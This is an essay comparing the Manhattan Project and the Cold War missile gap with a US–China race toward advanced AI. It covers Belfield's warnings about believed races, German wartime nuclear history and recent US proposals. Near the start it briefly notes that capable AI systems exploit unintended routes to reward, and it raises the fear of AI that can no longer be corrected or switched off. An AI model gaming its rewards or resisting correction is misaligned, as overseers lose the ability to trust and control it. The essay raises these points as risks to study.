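# The Manhattan Project and the Missile Gap as Comparisons for an AI Race

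## The two comparisons and how to test them

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and analysts believed in a missile gap, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. People now compare both episodes to the competition between the United States and China over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Those who want the United States to move faster tend to cite the Manhattan Project as proof that a government can reach a hard technical goal quickly if it concentrates money and talent on it. People who doubt that China is close behind, or that it is racing at all, cite the missile gap.

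The usual finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, but definitions vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts a system as AGI only if it matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only that it can do most cognitive tasks, and notes that a few writers think AGI has already arrived. On a loose enough definition, the race to AGI is over and the remaining race is to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

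Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers cannot yet do this reliably. They train systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country or company as racing to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the aim of getting there before others. Such an actor avoids rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. The fear is that developers who expect a rival to overtake them will spend less time on safety and lose control of what they build. They could create an AI that is more capable than people, has goals nobody intended, and can no longer be corrected or switched off. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study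 systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

### The two episodes

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped to draft, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might lead to a new kind of bomb and that Germany might be pursuing one. Little happened for two years. After Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941, the work grew into a crash programme, meaning a well-funded effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible, accepting waste to save time. Scientists, many of them refugees from Europe, worked under army control at closed sites such as Los Alamos in New Mexico. Germany had decided against a comparable effort, and it surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The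 Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the project, tested its own bomb in 1949.

The missile gap began with real Soviet successes. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and in October it put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. American missile tests were failing at the time. Americans feared that Soviet missiles could destroy their bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. The Gaither Report, written by a panel of advisers to the president, warned of the danger that November. Intelligence agencies forecast a large Soviet missile force within a few years, and politicians, including John F. Kennedy, told voters that the country was falling behind. The United States hurried to build ICBMs. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found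 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles, fewer than the United States had.

### Different questions, different uses

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear weapons appear to have won out over other comparisons for AI, and notes that a congressional commission and the US energy secretary have both borrowed the wartime project's name. The historian Adam Tooze thinks the borrowing does harm. His Caixin column *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026) ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project") argues that talk of Los Alamos creates urgency and drama but also reassures people, giving them a cleaned-up picture of a technology that came out of private firms and the commercial logic of search engines and advertising.

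The missile-age comparisons are just as current. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). That is a gap claim, a public claim that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in a decisive capability. Vagle (2026) is sceptical in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, arguing that those who say a slower pace in the United States would let China win misread what China can do.

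The two comparisons address different questions. Admirers of the Manhattan Project use it as a guide to how to run a race, and they take for granted that there is one. The missile gap bears on whether there is a race, or whether the rival is as close as people say. Someone could consistently believe that an American crash programme would succeed and that it is unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list what a believer in racing has to assume: that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it would give a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival), that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is racing or soon will be. The missile gap is a reason to doubt the last assumption, but it has no bearing on whether AGI is feasible.

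People also put a single comparison to several uses. The scholar Yuen Foong Khong held, as The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* summarises the idea, that decision-makers use historical cases to grasp and evaluate new situations and to forecast how their actions will turn out. It helps to separate three of these uses:

- **To describe.** "The contest over AI resembles the early nuclear age." This commits the speaker to very little beyond some informative likeness.
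- **To predict.** "Spies will carry off the secrets, as they did in the 1940s." The causes that produced the old result must now be at work again.
- **To recommend.** "Congress should fund a crash programme." This needs a prediction and also a judgement that the predicted result would be a good one. The Manhattan Project delivered its bomb, and both Einstein and Szilard came to regret their part in it.

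Speakers easily move from describing a situation to recommending a response. *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 comparisons for AI, cites a 2011 experiment on crime policy. Participants who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures than those who read about it as a "beast", but most people in both groups favoured law-and-order responses.

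### Belfield's essay

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, discusses the two episodes together in his essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022). The essay draws mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. Belfield addressed it to people who worry about the dangers of AI, because he thought they might one day help start the race they fear.

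Belfield argues that in both periods some of the ablest people of their generation became convinced that they were racing an expansionist, totalitarian enemy for a decisive weapon. They therefore lobbied for an American sprint and then worked on it. The belief was false each time, since Germany chose not to sprint for a bomb and the Soviet Union chose not to build up ICBMs when it first could. On this account, the American effort mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. AI researchers could repeat the error if they came to believe in an "AGI gap" with an unsafe or malicious opponent. Both episodes were believed races, in which one side thinks it is racing whether or not the rival is making a comparable effort. This use of the Manhattan Project is nearly the reverse of the official one, because the essay treats a project that others admire for its speed as an earlier missile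 gap.

The claim about effects is the least secure step. Belfield suggests that the sprints advanced the bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by around five years, but these are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. The guess about the bomb has some support. Belfield points out that the United States did almost nothing between 1939 and 1941, and that no other major power ran a serious programme through the war, which suggests that the sprint was unusual and needed a deliberate push. But the Soviet Union had already flown an ICBM, and the United States would surely have followed at some pace without a sprint.

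Belfield draws three lessons. The first is to *make sure you are actually in a race*. Nobody should back a sprint without high confidence that a rival is sprinting, and evidence could come from leading researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of computing hardware, government spending, and espionage. The second is to *be careful about secrecy*. Some secrecy is justified, but in both episodes it kept people who could have corrected the mistaken belief from doing so, and the estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret. The third is *not to give up your power as an expert too easily*. A sprint needs experts first to argue for it and then to do the work. One reader found this lesson puzzling, since the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively in support of a wrong belief. Belfield replied that experts should not join the advocacy merely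 because a race looks inevitable, and should be ready to leave if the race turns out to be imaginary. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb, lost the argument, and went on working for the programme.

Readers raised two deeper objections. The first was that the fears might have been correct, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was a possible outcome in 1940. The second was that calling the project a mistake because Germany happened to hold back may be only hindsight. Belfield largely agreed and called the early decisions defensible, but stressed that accurate information would have been valuable at the time, and that the American build-up continued even after such information arrived in 1944 and 1961. Belfield and Christian Ruhl went further in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), writing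 that the scientists were "surely right" to sprint in 1942 given what they knew, and that not every sprint is mistaken.

The other objection was to the choice of cases. American intelligence has also underestimated rivals, as when it expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first bomb. The essay mentions this but draws no conclusion from it. Belfield accepted that two chosen episodes cannot show which error is more common, and described the essay as a cautionary tale meant to make researchers stop and check. That description is fair, because the essay gives a reason to examine the evidence about a rival closely before sprinting but does not estimate how often beliefs about a rival are false.

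### Three questions for any comparison

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form that all arguments by analogy share: a source case resembles a target case in certain known respects, the source has some further feature, and therefore the target has that feature or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty. The philosopher Thomas Reid used such an argument in 1785 when he reasoned that other planets may have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

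Nor does it help to count likenesses. Swans of the same colour and line segments of the same length obey the same formal rules (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), yet nobody should expect equal lines to gather in flocks. A shared feature supports the conclusion only if something connects the two, usually a cause. That yields three questions:

1. Did the past case really have the feature?
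2. Does AI have it too?
3. Does the conclusion depend on it?

Sometimes nobody knows the answer to the middle question, and much about China's intentions is unknown in this way. The doubt matters more when the speaker wants to draw a stronger conclusion. A loose similarity is enough to support a weak conclusion, such as "check whether the rival is racing", but not a recommendation to spend heavily and set safety rules aside.

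*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) partly defends looser comparisons. It reviews 43 works and finds that scholars often use nuclear history for vocabulary, for warnings, or to make bold proposals thinkable, and that none of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike. We can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI because the two technologies differ. This is a good reason to study the history, but anyone who applies a specific conclusion from the bomb to AI still has to answer the three questions. The last is hard to settle from a single case, because there was no second Manhattan Project without the disputed feature to compare with the first.

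The United States kept the purpose of the Manhattan Project from most of the American public until Hiroshima, but it failed to keep the bomb's designs from the Soviet Union, which became its rival. Anyone who argues that the United States could build AGI in secret because it built the bomb in secret therefore needs to specify whom the secret would be kept from.

Private companies do most of the leading AI work and sell the results to anyone who will pay. Gibbons cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to such a public release. A government project could be more closed, but it would still have to prevent theft of the trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported in 2025 that AI companies generally stood at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level protects against the best-resourced state attackers.

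The answer to the last question depends on the conclusion. If the speaker means that Washington could hide a project from voters for a few years, the Manhattan Project lends some support, though it relied heavily on wartime censorship and remote sites. If the speaker means that the United States could keep AGI out of China's hands, the argument requires secrecy from the rival. The Manhattan Project lacked that secrecy, so it counts against the claim. In a study that Hatz reviews, the philosopher Toby Ord inferred that even with security on the level of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind, so it would be unwise to put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. This does not prove that a country could not keep AGI secret from a rival, but an argument that it could needs support from something other than the Manhattan Project.

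## The race against a German bomb that was not being built

The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany is the clearest case of a race based on a mistaken belief about the rival. Many scientists who started the American project feared they were behind, but Germany had only a small research project on nuclear energy. Preston (2016), in *The Nazi Atomic Bomb*, describes how hidden microphones in Britain recorded the shock and disbelief of ten captured German scientists as they heard about Hiroshima.

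### From fission to a full programme

In December 1938 Otto Hahn, working in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. This process, called fission, releases energy. Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann proposed that it also releases neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction. In April 1939 German officials held a conference in Berlin on the discovery, and Germany then banned exports of uranium compounds.

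In his letter to Roosevelt (1939), dated 2 August, Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that researchers at an institute in Berlin were repeating American work on uranium. He did not write that Germany was building a bomb. He thought a chain reaction almost certain in the near future, but called a bomb "conceivable – though much less certain" and suspected that it would be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a secure supply of ore, and some extra money for experiments that universities were funding. The timeline in *Are you really in a race?* overstates this by describing the letter as advocating a Manhattan Project. Roosevelt received the letter only in October, according to the Library of Congress (2020), and by then Germany had invaded Poland.

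The case that a bomb was practical came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out how a bomb could use nearly pure uranium-235, a rare, light form of uranium. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum (1940) estimated that about a pound would be enough and that separating it might take several months. Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone else had thought of this, but because the underlying data were public, they thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was already working on a bomb. They also allowed that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of it.

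Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain should start work on a bomb without waiting to learn whether Germany was building one. They thought no shelter could withstand such a bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a British one, and it would be too late to start building it once Germany was known to have its own. They also believed that a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice. If so, failing to find one in Germany would prove little. They suggested watching German purchases of uranium and the movements of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method.

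Newspapers added to the worry. Preston quotes a May 1940 report that every German scientist in the field had been ordered to drop all other research, and another from February 1941 that Germans had found a way to concentrate explosive uranium. In 1941 the British government's MAUD committee estimated what a bomb would require and recommended working with the Americans. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme that October.

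The United States had not yet made an organised attempt to learn what Germany was doing. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, dates the start of American atomic intelligence to 1942, when scientists set up an improvised group that relied on their European contacts. That March, Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that it would be "an exceedingly serious matter" if the enemy succeeded first. The army formally established the Manhattan Project in August. General Leslie Groves took charge in September and obtained the highest priority for scarce materials.

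The fear of a German bomb outlasted any real danger. In the summer of 1943 Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate on the project, urged Groves to warn the American public of a possible atomic attack. That August, more than a year after Germany had passed up its chance to build a bomb, the committee overseeing the project reported that if the war dragged on, Germany might have a usable one first and the United States might have to absorb the first blows. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) quotes the report.

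### Why Germany did not try

*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) traces the German uranium project through German reports. The army took over uranium research when the war began. In December 1941, as the Russian front deteriorated, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army decided to hand the project back to the civilian research council. In its February 1942 review, the army planned first for a working reactor, which might drive ships or supply power. It also mentioned an explosive made from uranium or from the new element later called plutonium, but concluded that nobody could yet judge the prospects.

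In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, considered whether Germany should build a bomb. He and the physicists expected it to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the same materials and workers. Belfield adds that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Speer turned instead to the V-2 rocket, which cost about 2 billion marks. Germany spent roughly 10 million marks on nuclear research during the whole war.

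Belfield says Hitler decided against an atomic programme, but Popp and colleagues think the project never got far enough for a real decision. Nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no account of how a bomb would work or how much material it would need. Heisenberg's contribution was half a page in a 42-page report on reactors, and it described a reactor running out of control rather than a bomb.

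The historian Mark Walker, who has written several books on the German project, disagrees in part. He accepts that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but argues that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject that because the project did no work on the physics of an explosive. Reed had been closer to the usual view a year earlier, when his review of Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* attributed the programme's failure to poor coordination, low priority and limited resources (Reed, 2025). On either interpretation, Germany did not run a crash programme.

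Popp and colleagues use the American project to estimate what Germany would have needed to build a bomb. They conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944 if Germany had started a determined project by about the middle of 1940, but they consider success very unlikely even then. The German bomb that Frisch and Peierls feared in March 1940 was therefore unlikely but physically possible.

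### How the Allies found out

Some reassuring evidence was available early. Peierls studied German physics journals during the first years of the war and saw that the country's leading physicists were still publishing on many subjects. He concluded that Germany had "no crash program", though a few people, probably including Heisenberg, were doing some atomic research. Around late 1941, his colleague Klaus Fuchs examined a German paper on separating isotopes and found it of little practical use, but warned that it could be a decoy.

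Shipments of heavy water, a rare form of water that helps sustain a chain reaction, were more ambiguous. Germany had occupied Norway, which had the world's only large plant for making it. According to the New York Review of Books, the Allies knew that Germany was accumulating heavy water and could think of no use for it except a chain reaction. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, adds that by the summer of 1942 a Norwegian informant had told the British that the shipments went to only two places, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig. These destinations suggested laboratory research, which made the shipments less alarming, but on this account the British did not share the information with the Americans.

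American scientists were also finding clues in published research. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to a security officer about a German paper on uranium that had just appeared in an open journal. At face value it implied that the Germans were far behind, which could lower the estimate of the threat. But Oppenheimer cautioned that it might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance", so deception could not be ruled out.

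Groves created the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies across Europe and gather evidence from inside Germany's laboratories. Colonel Boris Pash commanded it, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its chief scientist. According to HistoryNet, the team entered Strasbourg with American troops in November 1944. The German scientists they detained there would not talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of papers. By late 1944 Alsos had established that Germany had made almost no progress towards a bomb. The mission eventually gathered about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the preliminary stages of one. Houghton considers the intelligence effort a success because it convinced American leaders who had a deep-seated belief in German science.

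### Rotblat leaves and the others stay

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, moved to Liverpool in 1939. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he hated the idea of building an atomic bomb, but by that November he feared a German one more. He persuaded himself that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one. He joined the British scientists at Los Alamos in January 1944.

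Rotblat's account, *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), describes how that reason stopped applying. In March 1944 Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked. He also reasoned that if the Americans needed so much time to build a bomb, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. He stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. In late 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he asked to leave.

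The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded with a thick file of claims that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat disproved enough of it that the officer conceded it was worthless, but he still had to promise not to discuss why he was leaving. The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Daniel Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, writes that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation to keep him quiet. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Ellsberg calls him the only scientist to resign because there was no German threat.

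One reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that Rotblat had acted on information available to every other scientist at Los Alamos. The others could certainly see how slowly the American work was going. It is harder to know how far the intelligence about Germany had spread, since Groves compartmentalized information. But everyone knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, and the work continued.

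Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. In July 1945 seventy scientists did sign a petition, organised by Leo Szilard, that recalled the original aim of defending against the Nazis. They asked President Truman to hold back the bomb unless Japan refused to surrender, but did not ask him to end the project.

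The officials in charge had motives that did not depend on Germany. Makhijani found that in May 1943 a high-level committee discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. One reason was that the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Makhijani calls the evidence fragmentary, and the committee was far from a firm plan. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was amazed when Makhijani told him about the discussion in 1995. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered.

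Officials also needed a result to justify the money they had spent and the many resources they had taken from other war work. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Makhijani concludes that by late 1944 the effort had a momentum of its own. Popp and colleagues agree, noting that the war with Japan was still under way.

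### Was the project a mistake?

The scientists were wrong to believe that Germany was building a bomb, but whether they were unreasonable depends on what they could have known at the time. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, later said that young people who considered the bomb a mistake had not lived through the period when scientists believed they were "losing the race with Adolf Hitler".

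The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1941. Fission was a German discovery, Heisenberg had stayed in Germany, and the country had restricted uranium exports and captured the Norwegian heavy-water plant. None of this proved that Germany was building a bomb, since a modest research project would have left much the same traces. But wrongly assuming that it wasn't building one could have given Hitler a monopoly on the weapon. An American programme was therefore a sensible precaution even if a German bomb was improbable, and Belfield and Ruhl are right that the evidence at the time justified the decision to sprint.

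That defence is limited because the United States approved its programme before it had organised any effort to check on Germany, even though Peierls was showing in Britain how much a physicist could learn about German work from published sources. His findings might have made the Americans less certain that they were behind and given them a reason to reassess sooner, though they would not have justified cancelling the project in 1941.

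The case for urgency should also have weakened as the Americans learned what a bomb required. Frisch and Peierls had greatly underestimated the amount of uranium needed. By mid-August 1945 the separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had produced only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb, and by the end of the war they were using close to 1 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. Germany could not easily have hidden plants on that scale. By 1944, the Allies' failure to find one was therefore much stronger evidence against a German bomb project than it would have been in 1940. Rotblat's inference from the slow American pace also rested on the discovery that a bomb required such a large effort.

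The fear of Germany also does not justify everything the project later did. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb as a counter-threat. They warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. Someone can accept their reasons for building a bomb and still think that dropping it on Japan, which had no bomb to deter, needed a separate justification. The main one people have offered, that the bombing shortened the war, has nothing to do with a race.

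### Did the bomb come a decade early?

Belfield guesses that the sprint brought the bomb forward by perhaps ten years. He reasons that without the sprint, the United States would have found such an expensive project hard to justify in peacetime, and the Soviet Union would have been much slower with no secrets to steal. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in March 1953, he suggests, the prospects for international control might have been much better.

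The physicist Edward Teller, who worked at Los Alamos, argued, however, that the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had already made great progress, and that the project ensured the United States would get the bomb before the Soviet Union. Other evidence suggests that the idea of a bomb would not have stayed unused for long. French physicists filed a patent outlining a bomb in May 1939, and Frisch and Peierls apparently needed only a few days to write their memorandum. An American paper of June 1940 pointed physicists on both sides towards plutonium.

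Teller's own account, however, gives Belfield some support. Teller says the Soviets caught up in four years after American success had shown that a bomb was possible. Without that demonstration and the spying, they would probably have taken longer. Houghton reports that American experts after the war thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, even though they knew the Soviets had seen one work.

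A delay of several years therefore seems likely, but a full decade is less likely. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union would all have had to hold back into the mid-1950s, despite the start of the Cold War and published physics that any of them could use. It is also uncertain who would have finished first. A later bomb might have been safer if international controls were in place by then, but not if Stalin had obtained it before anyone else.

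### Two errors, and their equivalents in AI

The wartime scientists began their work in the false belief that Germany was building a bomb. This mistake was largely forgivable because the evidence was poor. By the end of 1944 the evidence was good, and it is harder to excuse the scientists and their superiors for not stopping, or even openly reconsidering, once the belief had been corrected.

A government could start an AI race on a false belief even if the reports it relied on were accurate. Suppose American officials learn that several prominent Chinese AI researchers have stopped publishing and that the Chinese government is buying large numbers of advanced chips. They conclude that China has begun a sprint to AGI, and launch one of their own. But the researchers might have joined a company that guards its work, and the chips might be for ordinary services. Germany's uranium ban and its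 research were also real, but the Allies misjudged their scale and purpose.

It would help to track what China's leading AI researchers publish, as Peierls did with German physicists. The evidence would be less clear than it was in physics, because AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret even when they are not racing.

A false alarm would not always show that someone had reasoned badly. Belfield worries about people perceiving an "AGI gap" whenever they give an opponent more than a 10 per cent chance of being first. If 10 per cent is the correct estimate, the opponent will fail to be first nine times out of ten. Acting on such odds was defensible in 1941, because a needless bomb project seemed much less dangerous than a German monopoly. The same odds would be a weaker reason to start an AI sprint, because the sprint might cause the disaster if hurried developers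 lost control of what they built.

**Failing to stop.** Suppose the American project has been running for two years when intelligence agencies find that China never attempted anything similar. By then the government has signed contracts for data centres, and officials have promised Congress a result. The researchers are close to a system they have wanted to build for their whole careers. Someone suggests that it would also be useful against Russia, or for economic growth. These may be good reasons to build it, but they are not the reasons people accepted the haste and the risk.

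Belfield, replying to the reader who raised Rotblat's case, agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than never starting one. He compared the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. President Nixon ended the American one unilaterally, while the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev expanded his, which a large military and industrial lobby supported. So governments can stop, but stopping gets harder as more people depend on the work.

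An AI project could prepare for this by deciding at the start which findings about China would trigger a review, and by promising to share those findings with the people building the system. If China turned out to be years behind, the developers could still continue the project and spend the extra time on alignment.

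## Whether a crash programme suits advanced AI

The Manhattan Project produced two types of working bomb within three years of the army taking charge. But a crash programme might not suit AI, even if China were racing to AGI.

### What officials have proposed

The best-known proposal comes from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, the commission recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) lists this first among the ten recommendations, out of 32, that the commission marked as especially significant.

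The commission suggested that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also suggested that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders before all others. The recommendation does not call for a government laboratory or a closed site, so it is less like Los Alamos than its name suggests. It also has no budget, deadline or safety requirement. The commission defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

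The commission does not appear to have repeated the idea. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) instead proposes a national quantum computing goal, "Quantum First", to be reached by 2030. In proposing it, the commission wrote that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers able to break codes, and that China is probably hiding its best work. Another recommendation, on competition in advanced technology, is classified, so the public cannot tell whether it concerns AGI.

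The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control the technologies behind AI, from chips to trained models. According to Radio Free Asia's summary (2026), the main AI proposals are defensive. The commission wants independent security checks before Americans use Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run) for sensitive purposes. It also wants companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

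*Executive Order 14363*, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, launched the Genesis Mission and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The mission's goal is to use AI for science, and the order does not mention AGI. Under the order, the Department of Energy combines its supercomputers with government datasets and outside partners' resources in a single platform, where researchers can train models on scientific data and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The target fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors.

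The order does not set a budget either. Much of the plan depends on how much money Congress provides, and most of the deadlines are for lists, plans and reviews. The most demanding deadline gave the energy secretary 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform could start work on at least one scientific challenge. The energy department began quickly, signing agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in December 2025. It published a list of 26 challenges in February 2026 and offered $293 million for research teams in March. These are the opening stages of a research programme. The order leaves scientific results to annual reports, the first of which was due on 24 November 2026.

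### The argument and its premises

The case for a real crash programme is roughly as follows. The basic science of AGI is ready, so only engineering remains, and money can speed that up. Everyone will recognise the goal when the project reaches it. The cost is so high that only a government can pay. Once the project succeeds, the emergency is over and the country can return to normal.

All four premises were more or less true of the atomic bomb in 1942, although the last one held only for the wartime project itself. Joseph Martin, a historian of science, and Marta Halina, a philosopher, challenged the comparison around 2019. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, list these differences:

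1. Physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project started.
2. The project had a narrow, clearly defined technical problem.
3. Refugees from Europe and wartime recruitment had gathered an unusual share of the world's experts behind one goal.
4. The level of investment was unprecedented.
5. Fear of a Nazi bomb gave the work its urgency.

Some of these differences have shrunk since 2019, and the fourth has reversed. The fear behind the fifth was mistaken, but false beliefs can motivate people as much as true ones. An American government could create the same urgency by persuading people that China is close to AGI.

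### Is the science ready?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) use the term "runway" for the last stretch before a technical goal, when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a hugely funded engineering project could finish the job within a few years. They argue that if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its output on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to spend the money. A decade later, managers could assign one team to separate uranium and another to design the explosive lenses that would set off a plutonium bomb.

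Levin and Maas say that such a problem has a large surface area, meaning that many people can work on different parts of it at once. Progress on a problem with a small surface area may depend on a few theorists having the right ideas in the right order, and hiring thousands more researchers will not help much.

Levin and Maas considered three possibilities for AGI. The first was that a runway would appear later, after more basic research. The second was that researchers were already on the runway, because systems like GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, might reach human level if developers only added computing power and data. The third was that there would never be a runway, because AGI would come suddenly from one cheap discovery. Levin and Maas thought the first most likely.

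Levin and Maas's main evidence was the behaviour of companies and governments. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would have been investing far more if anyone could have made a convincing case that AGI was close enough to reach with a crash programme. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion a year, yet no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion a year. Training GPT-3 had cost about $12 million in computing.

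The same test now gives the opposite result. Companies and their investors are behaving as if they are on the runway. Five years later, Chessen and Martell (2025) wrote in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027.

They could still be wrong. Levin and Maas mention an earlier American programme, the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 in pursuit of something like AGI. Its managers had misjudged how much basic science was missing. Companies today can also earn money from systems that fall well short of AGI, which gives them a reason to spend that those managers lacked. A company may therefore build a large data centre because it expects many customers, even if it does not know how to build AGI.

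Martin and Halina thought that the missing science was a theory of intelligence. They argued that a crash programme would be a much riskier investment than the bomb was, because we do not understand how animals learn and reason flexibly. This objection is now much weaker as a point about capability, since developers have made AI far more capable since 2019 without such a theory, largely by training bigger systems on more data with more computing power.

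But our poor understanding of AI systems is still a strong objection to hurrying. The Manhattan Project's scientists understood fission well enough to calculate much of what their device would do before they tested it. AI developers can often make a system more capable without knowing how it works inside, which makes it hard to check what goals it has acquired. A government that doubles its spending can buy twice as many chips, but it cannot expect to understand the resulting systems twice as well, so a crash programme would probably speed up capability more than alignment.

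### Is there a finish?

The Trinity test in July 1945 showed that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. But researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI, as Martin and Halina point out. Scientists who study animals have similar trouble agreeing on which tests would show general intelligence.

Suppose Congress funds a project in 2027 and adopts the USCC's definition. Two years later the developers present a system that outperforms the best specialists in mathematics, programming and medicine, but makes strange mistakes when running an unfamiliar factory. The system does not meet the definition, which covers every task. Under a looser definition, systems that existed before the project began might already have qualified. The developers could argue for whichever definition kept their funding going, and politicians could pick the one that let them announce success before an election.

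People put up with waste, secrecy and rushed safety work in a crash programme because they expect these to last only a few years. A project with no agreed end could make them permanent. Congress could choose a narrower goal with an obvious test, such as an AI that finds and repairs software flaws better than any human team. Martin and Halina accept that narrow goals can have clear criteria, but such a project would no longer be a race to AGI.

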